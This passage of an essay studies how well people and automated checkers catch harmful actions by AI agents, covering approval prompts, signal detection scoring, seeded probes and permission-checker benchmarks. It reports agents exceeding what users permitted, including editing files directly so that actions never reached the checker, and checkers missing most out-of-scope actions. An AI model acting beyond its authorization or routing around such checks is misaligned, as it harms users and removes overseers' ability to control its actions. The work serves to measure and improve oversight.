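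Technical skill did not seem to make people more careful. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 35% of the warnings about fake sites, compared with 9% for those on Windows. However, Linux users were more careful than Windows users with Chrome's warnings about malicious software.

The malware warnings appeared only when the browser had grounds for suspicion, and they included advice to turn back. An ordinary approval prompt appears before safe and dangerous actions alike and includes no recommendation. In that respect it is closer to a consent dialog, so I would not expect people to heed it as often as they heeded the malware warnings.

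### Targets that seldom appear

The low-prevalence effect comes from research on visual search, in which people look through pictures for a target. In the original experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave people an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

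*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of rare and common targets from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people leaned much more towards answering "nothing there", by 1.8 times the typical spread between individuals. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, so expertise doesn't remove it.

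The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that weak results went unpublished. Most experiments also put targets in 2% to 5% of pictures. Few tested rates below 1%, though harmful agent requests are probably that rare.

The shift was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. It disappeared in some experiments without feedback, on road hazards, face matching and blood cells. In other tasks without feedback, people counted more borderline cases as targets when real ones became scarce, and a reviewer who did the same would refuse more harmless requests.

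Approval prompts give lopsided feedback. When the owner approves a harmless request, the task usually goes well, which confirms her choice. When she approves a request that leaks staff salaries, the task may seem to go just as well. This should make her more likely to approve later requests. Feedback had a similar effect in the search experiments, though nobody in them was reviewing an agent.

Rarity may also cause misses partly by reducing attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 members of the public with targets in 10% or 50% of pictures and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. If they are right, the two effects are less distinct than the statistics suggest.

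Researchers have had trouble reducing how often people miss rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017). Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also raised false alarms. Larger rewards for finding the rare target helped in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), but rarity had a stronger influence than reward.

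### Ten harmful requests in 10,000

Even a reviewer who resisted both effects would have a reason to approve more requests. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 91 of 120 harmful requests (75.8%) and 17 of 120 harmless ones (14.2%) when they saw the consequence version of the prompt. If the bakery owner refused requests at the same rates, and 10 of 10,000 were harmful, she would stop about eight harmful requests and about 1,415 harmless ones.

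At 50 requests a day, this would take her 200 days. She would wrongly refuse seven requests a day and rightly refuse one about every 26 days. She would seldom know which refusal was right, because the harm it prevented never happened. Her mistaken refusals would be obvious, because each would leave a task unfinished.

For every harmful request the reviewer stops, she blocks about 187 harmless ones. If each mistaken refusal takes her two minutes, she spends about six hours per harmful action prevented. That time is worth spending to keep staff salaries private, but not to prevent the purchase of a $25 lounge pass. Approving more readily is therefore partly a sensible response to rare and mostly minor harms.

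The table shows how this affects detection, using the standard model of signal detection. In this model, each request arouses some amount of suspicion, and the reviewer refuses it if that amount exceeds her threshold. Suspicion follows one bell curve for harmless requests and another, of equal width, for harmful ones. Her ability to tell the two kinds of request apart is the same in every row.

| False denial rate | Harmless requests refused | Detection rate | Harmful requests refused |
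|---|---|---|---|
| 14.2% | 1,415 | 76% | 7.6 of 10 |
| 3% | 300 | 46% | 4.6 of 10 |
| 1% | 100 | 29% | 2.9 of 10 |

If the owner raises her threshold until she refuses only 3% of harmless requests, she avoids more than 1,100 interruptions but lets through three more harmful actions. People would have a strong reason to make this trade in ordinary use, but the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment had little reason to, because half of the requests they reviewed were harmful.

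### Why did game players catch more than the testers?

Players of the browser game caught about two thirds of the threats, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Rarity is an obvious explanation, since about 34% of the game's commands were threats and each tester faced only one dangerous command in a whole session, but the game and the test also differed in many other ways.

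| | Game players | Testers |
|---|---|---|
| Forewarning | Knew they had to stop threats | Did not know what the study measured |
| Other work | None | A coding task |
| Number of prompts | About ten per game | Sometimes more than 50 before the dangerous one |
| Cost of a wrong answer | Lost points and a short freeze | No harm done |
| Time | 60 seconds for the whole game | No such countdown reported |
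| Harmful commands | From blatant to well disguised | All clearly dangerous |
| Participants | Volunteers, who could play again | Paid testers |

The countdown and the disguised commands made the game harder, but the other differences probably made it easier or attracted people who were keen to do well.

A rough calculation suggests that rarity alone does not explain the gap. Players caught 88% of the game's obviously destructive commands, which are the fairest comparison. If rarity shifted their threshold as much as it did in the first baggage experiment, they would still catch about 59%. Borrowing a figure from baggage scans is crude, but the shift would have to be far larger to lower the players' catch rate to 13.6%.

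Repetition during the session doesn't explain the rest either, because most testers approved the command even early on. Both habituation and growing confidence that nothing bad would appear could have contributed to the later fall. Wauters found that players of the game improved over the first few commands, then missed more towards the end. With so few prompts, time pressure is a more likely cause than habituation, and Wauters also suggests it as a possibility.

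Forewarning and the lack of other work probably explain much of the gap. Vance's students knew exactly which permissions to refuse, and they began at 87%. In the pop-up experiments, nobody told participants to expect a change, and between 28% and 47% noticed it after a single plain dialog. The tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The testers may also have been less careful because they had nothing to lose. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of a bank's website in which 53% of all participants clicked through an identity warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another laboratory study, nearly half of the participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

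An experiment could answer this question by giving people the same agent and the same harmful requests while varying how many prompts they see and how many of those are harmful. None of the main approval experiments did this. In Wauters's game and the studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues, between a third and a half of the requests were harmful or unwanted. Anthropic included one such request per session. Anthropic's comparison of early and late prompts comes closest, but harmful requests became rarer as the number of prompts rose, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

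## How can a reviewer's competence be measured?

An experiment that varied the number of prompts and the share of harmful ones would need a fair way to score reviewers. A product team needs one before it relies on users to stop harmful actions, and an employer needs one to decide who should approve an agent's payments. A score applies only to the kinds of requests and conditions used in the test, so the test's design matters at least as much as how the score is calculated.

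### A test that another team could run

Suppose a team wants to know how well office workers review the actions of an agent that handles email and files. It first has to decide who counts as a lay reviewer. It could recruit people who do this kind of office work, exclude anyone who has worked as a programmer, and record how often participants use agents. Volunteers from social media are easier to find, but the team would still need to ask about their occupations.

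The requests should come from logs of real agent sessions, with the users' permission and with private details replaced. They should include misunderstandings, overreach and planted instructions, and both local and cumulative violations. Variety is important because people's success depends so much on the example that a test with three harmful requests would mostly measure how hard those three were. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) found that, in a trial of simulated phishing emails at a large US hospital system, 1.8% of recipients clicked the link in the least successful email and 30.8% in the most successful.

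In a test of reviewers, software should insert the harmful part of each request, because an AI model may refuse to write it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well job candidates work with an AI assistant. When the researchers instructed the assistant to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials, it refused all five times and sometimes explained why, which revealed the trick. They now let the assistant reply normally and have a program add the errors afterwards.

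Before anyone takes the test, at least two people who know the user's instructions should judge independently whether each request is harmful. The team should report disputed requests separately. Otherwise it will count differences of opinion as reviewers' mistakes, as probably happened with the settings file in the browser game and the phone call to the airport in the travel study.

Each harmful request needs a closely matched harmless one. For example, one request might send an auditor the summary totals and the other the individual invoices, with the recipient, file name and length kept the same. This prevents participants from succeeding just by refusing anything that mentions deletion or an unfamiliar address. Hossain and colleagues wrote 36 matched pairs of tasks to test their monitor. In a test of people, each participant should see only one request from a pair, because seeing both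 would show them what to look for. Peh and colleagues put true but surprising statements beside the planted errors, so that candidates who object to anything surprising lose marks.

Participants should have other work to do, such as planning an event with the agent's help, so that the approval prompts interrupt them as they would in ordinary use. They can know the team is evaluating them without knowing what it is measuring, as in Anthropic's experiment. Afterwards, the team should explain the purpose to participants and let them withdraw their answers.

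The team also has to choose and report the prevalence of harmful requests. To separate the effect of seeing few harmful requests from the effect of reviewing many prompts, it could give two groups 100 prompts each, with 50 harmful requests in one group and two in the other, and give a third group only 20 prompts at one of those rates. The harmful requests should appear at random points, because if they all came late, the team could mistake fatigue for poor judgment.

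For every request, the software should record the decision, the time it took and the participant's confidence in it, from 50% to 100%. Asking for reasons after each decision could make people more careful, so the team should ask only at the end, about harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The team could borrow a method from Peh and colleagues, who switch off the assistant and ask candidates to describe the work they submitted. A candidate who describes it correctly gets credit for the description even if the work is wrong.

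One way to measure a reviewer's competence is to ask what they think they approved. Suppose a reviewer wrongly lets an agent email a list of staff salaries to an accountant. A reviewer who knew the email contained salaries but thought the accountant needed them has made a different mistake from one who never noticed the attachment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists poor interfaces, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation or training among the reasons people miss warning signs. The reviewer's decision alone doesn't show which of these problems to fix.

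### Calculating sensitivity and response bias

Both measures start by converting each rate into a z-score. On a standard bell curve, the z-score of a percentage is the point that has that percentage of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The two formulas are:

d' = z(detection rate) − z(false denial rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false denial rate)]

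*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check other systems' work, describes d' as how different flawed and sound work look to the reviewer, and c as the reviewer's threshold for judging work flawed. A d' of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The reviewer leans towards approving if c is positive and towards refusing if it is negative.

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) points out that a simpler measure, the detection rate minus the false denial rate, still depends on how readily a reviewer refuses requests as well as on her ability. If a reviewer with a d' of 1.77 refuses 14% of harmless requests, her detection rate is 62 percentage points above her false denial rate. If she refuses only 1% of them, the gap is 28 points, although her ability is the same.

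Applied to the pooled decisions from Hossain and colleagues' four interfaces, the formulas give these results.

| | Detection rate | False denial rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact arguments | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Restriction and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

For the short description, z(45.0%) is −0.13 and z(8.3%) is −1.38. Their difference is about 1.26, and the negative of their average is 0.75.

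People with richer displays were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and more willing to refuse. Better discrimination accounts for much of the increase in harmful requests caught. If people using the consequence version had refused only 8.3% of harmless requests, as people with the short description did, they would still have caught about 65% of harmful ones at their d' of 1.77, compared with 45% for the short description.

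The evidence that people refused more is stronger than the evidence that they discriminated better. If all decisions are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in d' from the first display to the last is about −0.02 to 1.06, while the interval for the fall in c is 0.30 to 0.84. Between the log and the consequence version, d' rose by only 0.17, with an interval of −0.35 to 0.69.

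A high c isn't necessarily a fault. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best threshold, which in simplified form is:

β = (harmless requests ÷ harmful requests) × (cost of a wrong refusal ÷ cost of a wrong approval)

A reviewer should refuse when what she sees is more than β times as likely to come from a harmful request as from a harmless one. Half the requests in the volunteers' experiment were harmful, so if both mistakes were equally bad, β would be 1 and the best c would be 0. All four groups approved more readily than that. But suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and a wrong approval is 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Then β is about 10, and the best c for a reviewer with a d' of 1.77 is about 1.3. She would refuse only 1.4% of harmless requests and catch about a third of harmful ones.

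These calculations assume that the bell curves of suspicion for harmless and harmful requests are equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov consider this assumption especially doubtful, and a team cannot check it from approvals and refusals alone. It can check it if reviewers also record their confidence, which is another reason to collect those ratings. Each decision and its confidence rating together give a point on a scale from "surely harmful" to "surely harmless". The team can recalculate both rates with the cut-off at each point on that scale, then plot them as a curve that shows whether the assumption holds.

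### Differences hidden by pooling

A pooled d' can be wrong even when the curves have the right shape. For example, two reviewers might both have a d' of 2, but one is suspicious and refuses 98% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones, while the other is easy-going and refuses 50% and 2%. Averaging their rates gives 74% and 26%, which correspond to a d' of only 1.28.

Differences between requests can have the same effect. *Problematic effects of aggregation in zROC analysis and a hierarchical modeling solution* (Morey, Pratte and Rouder, 2008) works through a memory test in which people were more inclined to say they had seen some words than others. The true d' was 2 for every word, but the pooled data gave 1.43. Collecting more data would not have helped, because the error comes from averaging the rates before converting them to d'.

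The pooled values for the four interfaces are therefore probably somewhat too low. They could also distort the comparison between interfaces if general suspicion varied more among the people using one interface than among those using another, which is quite possible with 20 people in each group.

Calculating d' separately for each person avoids this, but each volunteer saw only six harmful and six harmless requests. Someone who refused all six harmful requests has a detection rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a refusal and one request to the count, so six out of six becomes 6.5 out of 7. A person who answered all 12 requests correctly would then get a d' of 2.93, however good they were.

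A better approach is a multilevel model, which estimates each person's sensitivity and leaning and uses the whole group's results to make estimates from small samples more stable. It can also account for some requests being harder than others. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) recommends this approach and provides free software for it. Hossain and colleagues applied their own multilevel model to approval rates, not to d' and c.

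### Is the reviewer's confidence worth anything?

Calibration is the match between a reviewer's confidence and her accuracy. A well-calibrated reviewer is right in about 80% of the cases where she says she is 80% sure. The Brier score reflects both calibration and accuracy. It is the average squared gap between her confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. If she says 90%, a right decision scores (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and a wrong one scores (0 − 0.9)², or 0.81. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

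The volunteers' scores improved from 0.210 with the short description to 0.187, 0.164 and 0.143 with the consequence version. But people who are right more often usually get lower scores, even if their confidence doesn't help identify which answers are right. If everyone had given their group's average accuracy as their confidence every time, the four scores would have been 0.216, 0.196, 0.174 and 0.155. So nearly all of the improvement came from more correct decisions, and people's confidence added little information in any group. Programmers judging assertions were also about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

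Brier scores also depend on the share of requests that are harmful. If 5% are harmful, a reviewer who approves everything and always says she is 95% sure is perfectly calibrated. Her score is 0.048, much better than that of any group of volunteers, even though she stops no harmful requests. A team should therefore report confidence separately for harmful and harmless requests, and should not compare Brier scores from tests with different shares of harmful requests.

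### How many decisions are enough?

If the true unsafe approval rates are 32.5% with the log and 24.2% with the consequence version, a study needs about 455 independent decisions on harmful actions per interface to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference (80% power). Hossain and colleagues had 120 per interface, which would have given them only about a 30% chance even if all the decisions had been independent. If the true difference is half as large, the required number rises to about 1,900 per interface.

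Repeated decisions by one person are not independent, because a reviewer who is careless once tends to be careless again. Suppose two decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, where 0 means no resemblance and 1 means they always match. One person's decisions on six harmful requests then give as much information as three decisions from different people, and the study would need about 152 people for each interface instead of 20. Showing everyone the same few requests creates a similar problem, which adding participants does not solve.

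Realistic prevalence makes the test much longer. To see six harmful requests at a prevalence of 2%, each participant would have to answer 300 requests, which would take nearly three hours at the 33 seconds people needed with the consequence version. One alternative is to give each of 455 people 50 requests, one of them harmful. This makes the decisions independent but, as in Anthropic's experiment, can't show how consistent each person is.

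To certify an individual reviewer, an employer might want to claim with 95% confidence that she catches at least 90% of harmful requests. If her true rate were only 90%, she would catch 29 in a row with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. She therefore needs to catch at least 29 harmful test requests without a miss. The table gives the number needed for other claims.

| Claimed detection rate | Test requests needed with no misses | With one miss |
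|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

A short test is weak evidence of a reviewer's competence. A reviewer who catches five harmful requests out of five may still miss almost half of all harmful requests. Peh and colleagues use the same arithmetic to check whether an AI model can pass their test questions alone. If the model fails five times in a row, they can conclude only that its success rate is below 45%.

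A reviewer who catches 95% of harmful requests on average has only a 23% chance of completing the 29-request test without a miss, so the employer should decide beforehand whether to use a longer test that allows a miss. The test also needs harmless requests, because a reviewer who refuses everything would otherwise pass. The result applies only to the kinds of request tested, so a test of 29 suspicious email addresses would not show whether a reviewer catches cumulative violations.

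### Planting probes in ordinary work

Seeded probes can show how someone reviews requests after months of harmless ones, which a test on a single afternoon can't. The probes are harmless imitations of harmful requests that a product mixes in with the real ones.

Airports have long used a similar method called threat image projection. The software adds a picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer reports it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these events from 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The system was set to add a threat to 2.9% of bags.

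A probe must be safe to approve. Anthropic ensured this by changing only the text on the screen. In live use, though, the reviewer's answer to the altered text doesn't settle whether the real action should go ahead, so the product should reveal the probe and then ask about the real request. Airport systems work in a similar way. After an officer reports a false threat, the system removes it and requires a second look at the bag.

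Reviewers should also know that probes exist, even if they don't know when to expect one. The hospital staff in Ho and colleagues' trial knew about the phishing exercises, and the organisation assured them that the results would not affect their jobs. The European Union, by contrast, requires extra training for airport officers who score below a set level, so each officer's score must be reliable. Someone who runs a bakery alone should be able to turn probes off, especially because a fake large payment could frighten her.

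Measuring a reviewer's competence takes many probes. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. They needed about 100 images per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. For decisions with personal consequences, they recommend at least 0.8. In the last six months of the study, officers caught more of the images and so differed less from one another. Reaching 0.7 then took 189 images, and reaching 0.9 would have taken 728, more than any officer saw.

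If the bakery owner answered 50 requests a day and 2.9% were probes, she would see 29 probes in about 20 days and 100 in about ten weeks. The airport figures won't transfer exactly, because fewer probes are needed when reviewers differ more. But a monthly exercise is clearly too infrequent to grade individuals. In the phishing trial, 9.7% of staff had clicked a link after one month, and 56% had clicked at least one after eight months. Hundreds avoided the first seven emails and then clicked the eighth.

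Immediate feedback on a probe also trains the reviewer, although the training may have little effect. Ho and colleagues assigned 19,789 employees to one of four kinds of training or to none. Those in the training groups saw a lesson whenever they clicked a simulated phishing link, while the others saw only an error page. Training lowered the average failure rate by just 1.7 percentage points. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed an interactive lesson were later 19% less likely to fail than those who started one without finishing, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Because every lesson changes the reviewer, a team that wants a clean measurement should withhold feedback until the test is over.

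People can also learn to recognise the tests. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research in which airport officers thought that about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that artificial-looking images could undermine the method. A reviewer could recognise an agent probe if it had an odd file name or was unrelated to the current task.

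*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year of simulated phishing in which the researchers took precautions to keep staff from recognizing the tests. Each person received at most ten simulated emails, all from different templates, and the researchers divided staff into 30 random groups so that close colleagues would be less likely to warn each other. Developers could also occasionally ask reviewers whether they thought a request was a test, and compare how often reviewers catch new test designs and repeated ones.

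The best way to check probe scores is with a more realistic test. At the airport, people tried to carry real prohibited items through security, and Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 of these attempts with the officers' scores on projected images. Officers who did better on the images were more likely to find the real items, but officers found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the images. Probe scores can therefore identify stronger reviewers and still overstate how many real threats they catch. To test people who review AI agents, an outside team could run an entire fake task in a test account, with a harmful request that follows naturally from the earlier steps.

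An automated checker can distort the results by blocking a probe before anyone sees it. Similarly, email filters in the phishing trial quarantined nearly all the messages to some groups, and the researchers had to exclude those groups for the affected months. To test the reviewer, a product should add the probe after the checker and use the kinds of harm that the checker tends to miss. Adding the probe before the checker tests the whole system. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this whole-system test for companies that use agents in AI research. The main measure would be the share of planted flaws that neither AI monitors nor people identify.

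Probes alone cannot provide a d', because they measure only detection. Real requests could supply the false denial rate, but people also refuse them for reasons other than safety. Similarly, Buser and colleagues could not calculate false alarms from the airport system's count of rejected bags, because officers had rejected many of them for breaking rules on liquids or electronics. An approval prompt could solve much of this by offering two ways to refuse, "This looks unsafe" and "I want it done differently". A team could then count as false denials only the harmless requests that the reviewer called unsafe, and count as detections only the probes called unsafe.

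## What detection rate can a deployment assume?

For routine prompts, a team that has not run its own test should assume that reviewers will catch almost no harmful actions. Most teams that release an agent have probably never tested the people who will approve its actions, but they still need a detection rate for their safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A team that assumes users will stop 90% of harmful payments needs evidence that such users do this in ordinary use, and no published study supports so high a figure for lay people.

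### Consumers, employees and trained operators

The table gives the closest evidence for each kind of reviewer. The figures in the last column are my judgment, and I set them low because overestimating detection would leave people unprotected.

| Who approves | Nearest evidence | Detection rate there | Assumption without a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer, many routine prompts | Paid testers busy with a coding task | 13.6%, and about 5% after 50 prompts | 5% at most |
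| Consumer, a rare prompt that shows the restriction and the consequence | Volunteers with no other work, half the requests harmful | 76% | 30% at most |
| Employee approving business actions | No direct test | – | Same as for consumers |
| Trained operator with a narrow task | Airport officers facing real prohibited items | 79% | None; measure first |

Consumers might do better than the testers because their own money and files are at stake, but many of them can't read a command. The 30% figure is based on the earlier estimate that the volunteers would stop about 29% of harmful requests if they refused only 1% of harmless ones.

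If a consumer understands that the agent wants to buy a $25 lounge pass with her money, her approval settles whether the purchase is acceptable, however a researcher would have scored it. But the bakery owner can't consent on behalf of the staff whose salaries are in the attachment, so a safety case has to count that leak as a harm even if she clicked "Continue".

Employees know which suppliers their firm pays and roughly how much, while volunteers judging an invented user's task had no such knowledge. The employer can also limit how many requests each person sees and plant harmful test requests to measure how many they catch. These are reasons to expect a higher detection rate, but no published experiment seems to have tested employees approving an agent's payments or emails. In the hospital phishing trial, more than half of the staff clicked at least one simulated phishing link within eight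 months, so having a job to protect does not make people reliably vigilant.

Employees who supervise agents may also be lay reviewers. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's website. Many of those employees presumably cannot tell whether a shell command is harmful.

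Trained operators review requests as their job. The airport officers who found 79% of the real items had training, regular test images and a defined set of things to look for, while an operator who approves agent actions has a much more varied task. A good test result can also go out of date. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more an automated system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to agents. Employers should retest operators after quiet periods and whenever the agent changes.

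### What a person adds to a checker

Teams often plan to use both an automated checker and a human reviewer. Anthropic's experiment shows what each catches that the other misses, because the checker judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the paid testers. Anthropic reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked six that the checker allowed. The other two cells of the table follow from the totals.

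| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The checker alone stops 89.0% of harmful commands. If a person also reviews each command and a refusal by either is enough to stop it, the rate rises to 89.6%. People caught only 5.2% of the harmful commands the checker missed (six of 116, 95% confidence interval about 2% to 11%), compared with 14.6% of those it blocked.

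It would therefore be wrong to multiply the two miss rates as if the errors were independent. That calculation gives 86.4% × 11.0%, or 9.5%, so both should have missed about 100 commands. They actually missed 110. The correct formula is:

combined detection rate = checker's rate + (1 − checker's rate) × person's rate on the checker's misses

The error from multiplying the two miss rates is small here because the testers caught so few harmful commands, but it would be larger with better reviewers. If a team's reviewers caught 76% of harmful commands overall, multiplying their miss rate by the checker's would predict that 2.6% of harmful commands get past both. But if their detection rate on the commands the checker missed were only about 38% of their overall rate, as it was for the testers, 7.8% would get past both, about three times as many.

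Some of the 116 commands were probably less blatant than the rest, which would explain why people missed more of them too. Some may not have been very dangerous, in which case the true combined rate is higher. The experiment also can't show what happens when people know that a checker has already approved a request. They might read less carefully, or more carefully because they see fewer prompts.

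The detection rate can be much lower if the user can overrule the checker. When Claude Code's checker blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way, but it may also ask the user to approve the action. If the testers had made the final decision on every blocked command, and had answered as they did in the experiment, only the 137 commands that both they and the checker refused would have stayed blocked. The detection rate would have fallen from 89% to 13%. Real users would see that the checker had objected, so they would surely refuse more often than the testers did. How much more often is uncertain, because three quarters of the alerts in the misleading-agent study did not lead people to report anything unusual. A safety case should count a block that the user can lift with one click as a warning.

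### Serious harm in flagged sessions

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm was also less common with the checker (2.4% of sessions) than with manual approval (6.3%). The same was true at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the safety systems flag each kind of session. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of checked ones, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all checked ones, and manual approval would look slightly safer. The comparison reverses whenever checked sessions are more than 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates. If a blocked attempt can cause a flag, the flagged checked sessions would include many in which nothing bad happened.

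The two groups probably also did different work. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and anyone who follows this advice adds risky sessions to the manual group. But Vorwerck writes that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with the checker, so a checked session may contain more actions and more chances for harm. If so, counting harm per action could make the checker look even better.

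Many users had turned off some prompts and may never have seen the harmful action, so the 6.3% doesn't measure what people miss, either. The comparison is some evidence that manual approval, as people actually use it, is no safer than the checker, but it can't show what would happen if the same people did the same work in both modes.

### When the user's instructions are unclear

A checker's miss rate depends heavily on the test. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the checker with synthetic examples. The checker missed 12% of these at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

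Another commissioned test, by Trajectory Labs, used 72 prompt injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models running with the checker. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without it, so the checker had almost nothing left to stop. The test is therefore stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of the checker's effectiveness.

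Independent researchers found far more misses when they gave agents ambiguous instructions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine operations work such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each request makes the user's goal clear but doesn't specify exactly what the agent may touch. Claude Code's checker missed 70.3% of the actions that went beyond what the user had permitted. It also blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions, so it blocked about three in ten actions whether or not they were permitted.

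The miss rate for the whole system was even higher, at 81.0%, because more than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the checker. Claude Code lets agents edit files inside the project without a check, and when the normal command for a cleanup was unavailable, agents edited the files directly. A safety case must count such actions as misses. The same applies to human review, because people can't refuse an action that the product never shows them.

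*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on the same requests in November. The checkers missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Their decisions also varied between runs. In three runs on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16. Using a stronger model did not reliably help. One test with the stronger model recorded only one miss in 24, but this was because the model refused to answer and the product blocks an action when it gets no answer.

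In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the study, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the agent's tool outputs.

The researchers then added the missing rule to each request (for example, that the agent may delete only Alex's files) and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

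| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, rule stated | Harmless blocked, original request | Harmless blocked, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the rules reduced both kinds of error. It also changed what the agents did, and none of the three proposed an out-of-scope action when they repeated the 128 tasks with the rules included. The rules came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, and ordinary users would write worse ones. Even with these rules, Codex's checker allowed 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorized but only moderately risky.

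These miss rates are therefore consistent with the 11% for clearly dangerous commands. A checker can recognise a command that wipes a disk, but it can't enforce a limit the user never stated. Similarly, in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history.

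Yang and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the same actions. An outside reviewer would lack the same information the checker lacked. The user who wrote the request may well be able to answer, but only if the prompt makes her think about who owns the files. "Delete 14 files?" probably wouldn't do that, but "Six of these 14 files belong to a colleague. Delete only yours?" might.

### Decisions to keep for people

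People have the clearest advantage over a checker when the right answer depends on what the user wants. A checker can block a payment to an address on a list of known frauds, but it can't detect that the user has decided to change accountants. Asking her is worthwhile only if the decision also matters, because each unimportant question uses up attention she may need later. The action should also be hard to undo, as sending an email is. If she can easily restore a deleted folder, she can let the agent delete it without asking and fix any mistake afterwards.

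The owner must also have few such decisions to make. Volunteers needed 33 seconds per request with the consequence version of the prompt. At that rate, 50 requests a day would take her almost half an hour. If a checker handled 48 of them, she could answer the other two in about a minute.

Several companies in Vorwerck's article generally let an automated checker approve routine actions and have people review sensitive ones. Before Anthropic released its checker, an engineer at Nuro had built a prototype that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. He now uses Anthropic's checker for his own code, but he reads each review the agent writes of other people's code before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health set the checker not to approve Slack messages or emails. An engineer at Gusto checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live cloud systems.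 Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, and the article doesn't report how many bad actions their manual reviews caught.

Some actions are too dangerous to leave to a quick approval. Anthropic's checker is designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to do this has to switch modes or run the command herself. That takes more deliberate effort than clicking a button, but nobody seems to have tested whether it leads to better decisions.

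### How often to interrupt

A team also has to decide when to interrupt a long task. *When Should Users Check?* treats this as a problem of saving the user's time. If each step of a ten-step task has a 90% chance of being right, the whole task has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰). Checking only at the end risks having to redo most of the work, but checking every step is tedious.

For each possible gap between one check and the next, the model calculates:

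expected time = time to confirm + P(no error) × time for the rest + Σ P(first error at step m) × (time to find it + time to correct it + time to redo the work + time for the rest)

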